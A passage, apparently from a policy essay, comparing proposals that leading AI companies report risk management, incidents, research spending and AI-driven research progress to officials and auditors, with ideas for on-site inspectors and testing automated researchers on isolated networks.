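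Fist and colleagues would require companies to disclose their risk management and incidents, but would let them choose whether to publish figures on their research. Chan, Davidson and their co-authors think governments should consider requiring companies to report those figures too, to officials and independent auditors. They want to know how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour, how much of the research AI does, and how fast algorithms are improving. Outsiders would need measures like these, including those GovAI proposed, to recognise a self-sustaining acceleration.

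The stronger requirement seems justified for the few leading companies, because confidential reports would avoid the risk of helping competitors and a voluntary system reveals least about the companies that opt out.

Chan, Davidson and their co-authors also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some AI companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants, and testing automated researchers on networks cut off from the outside world. They warn that badly designed powers to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.
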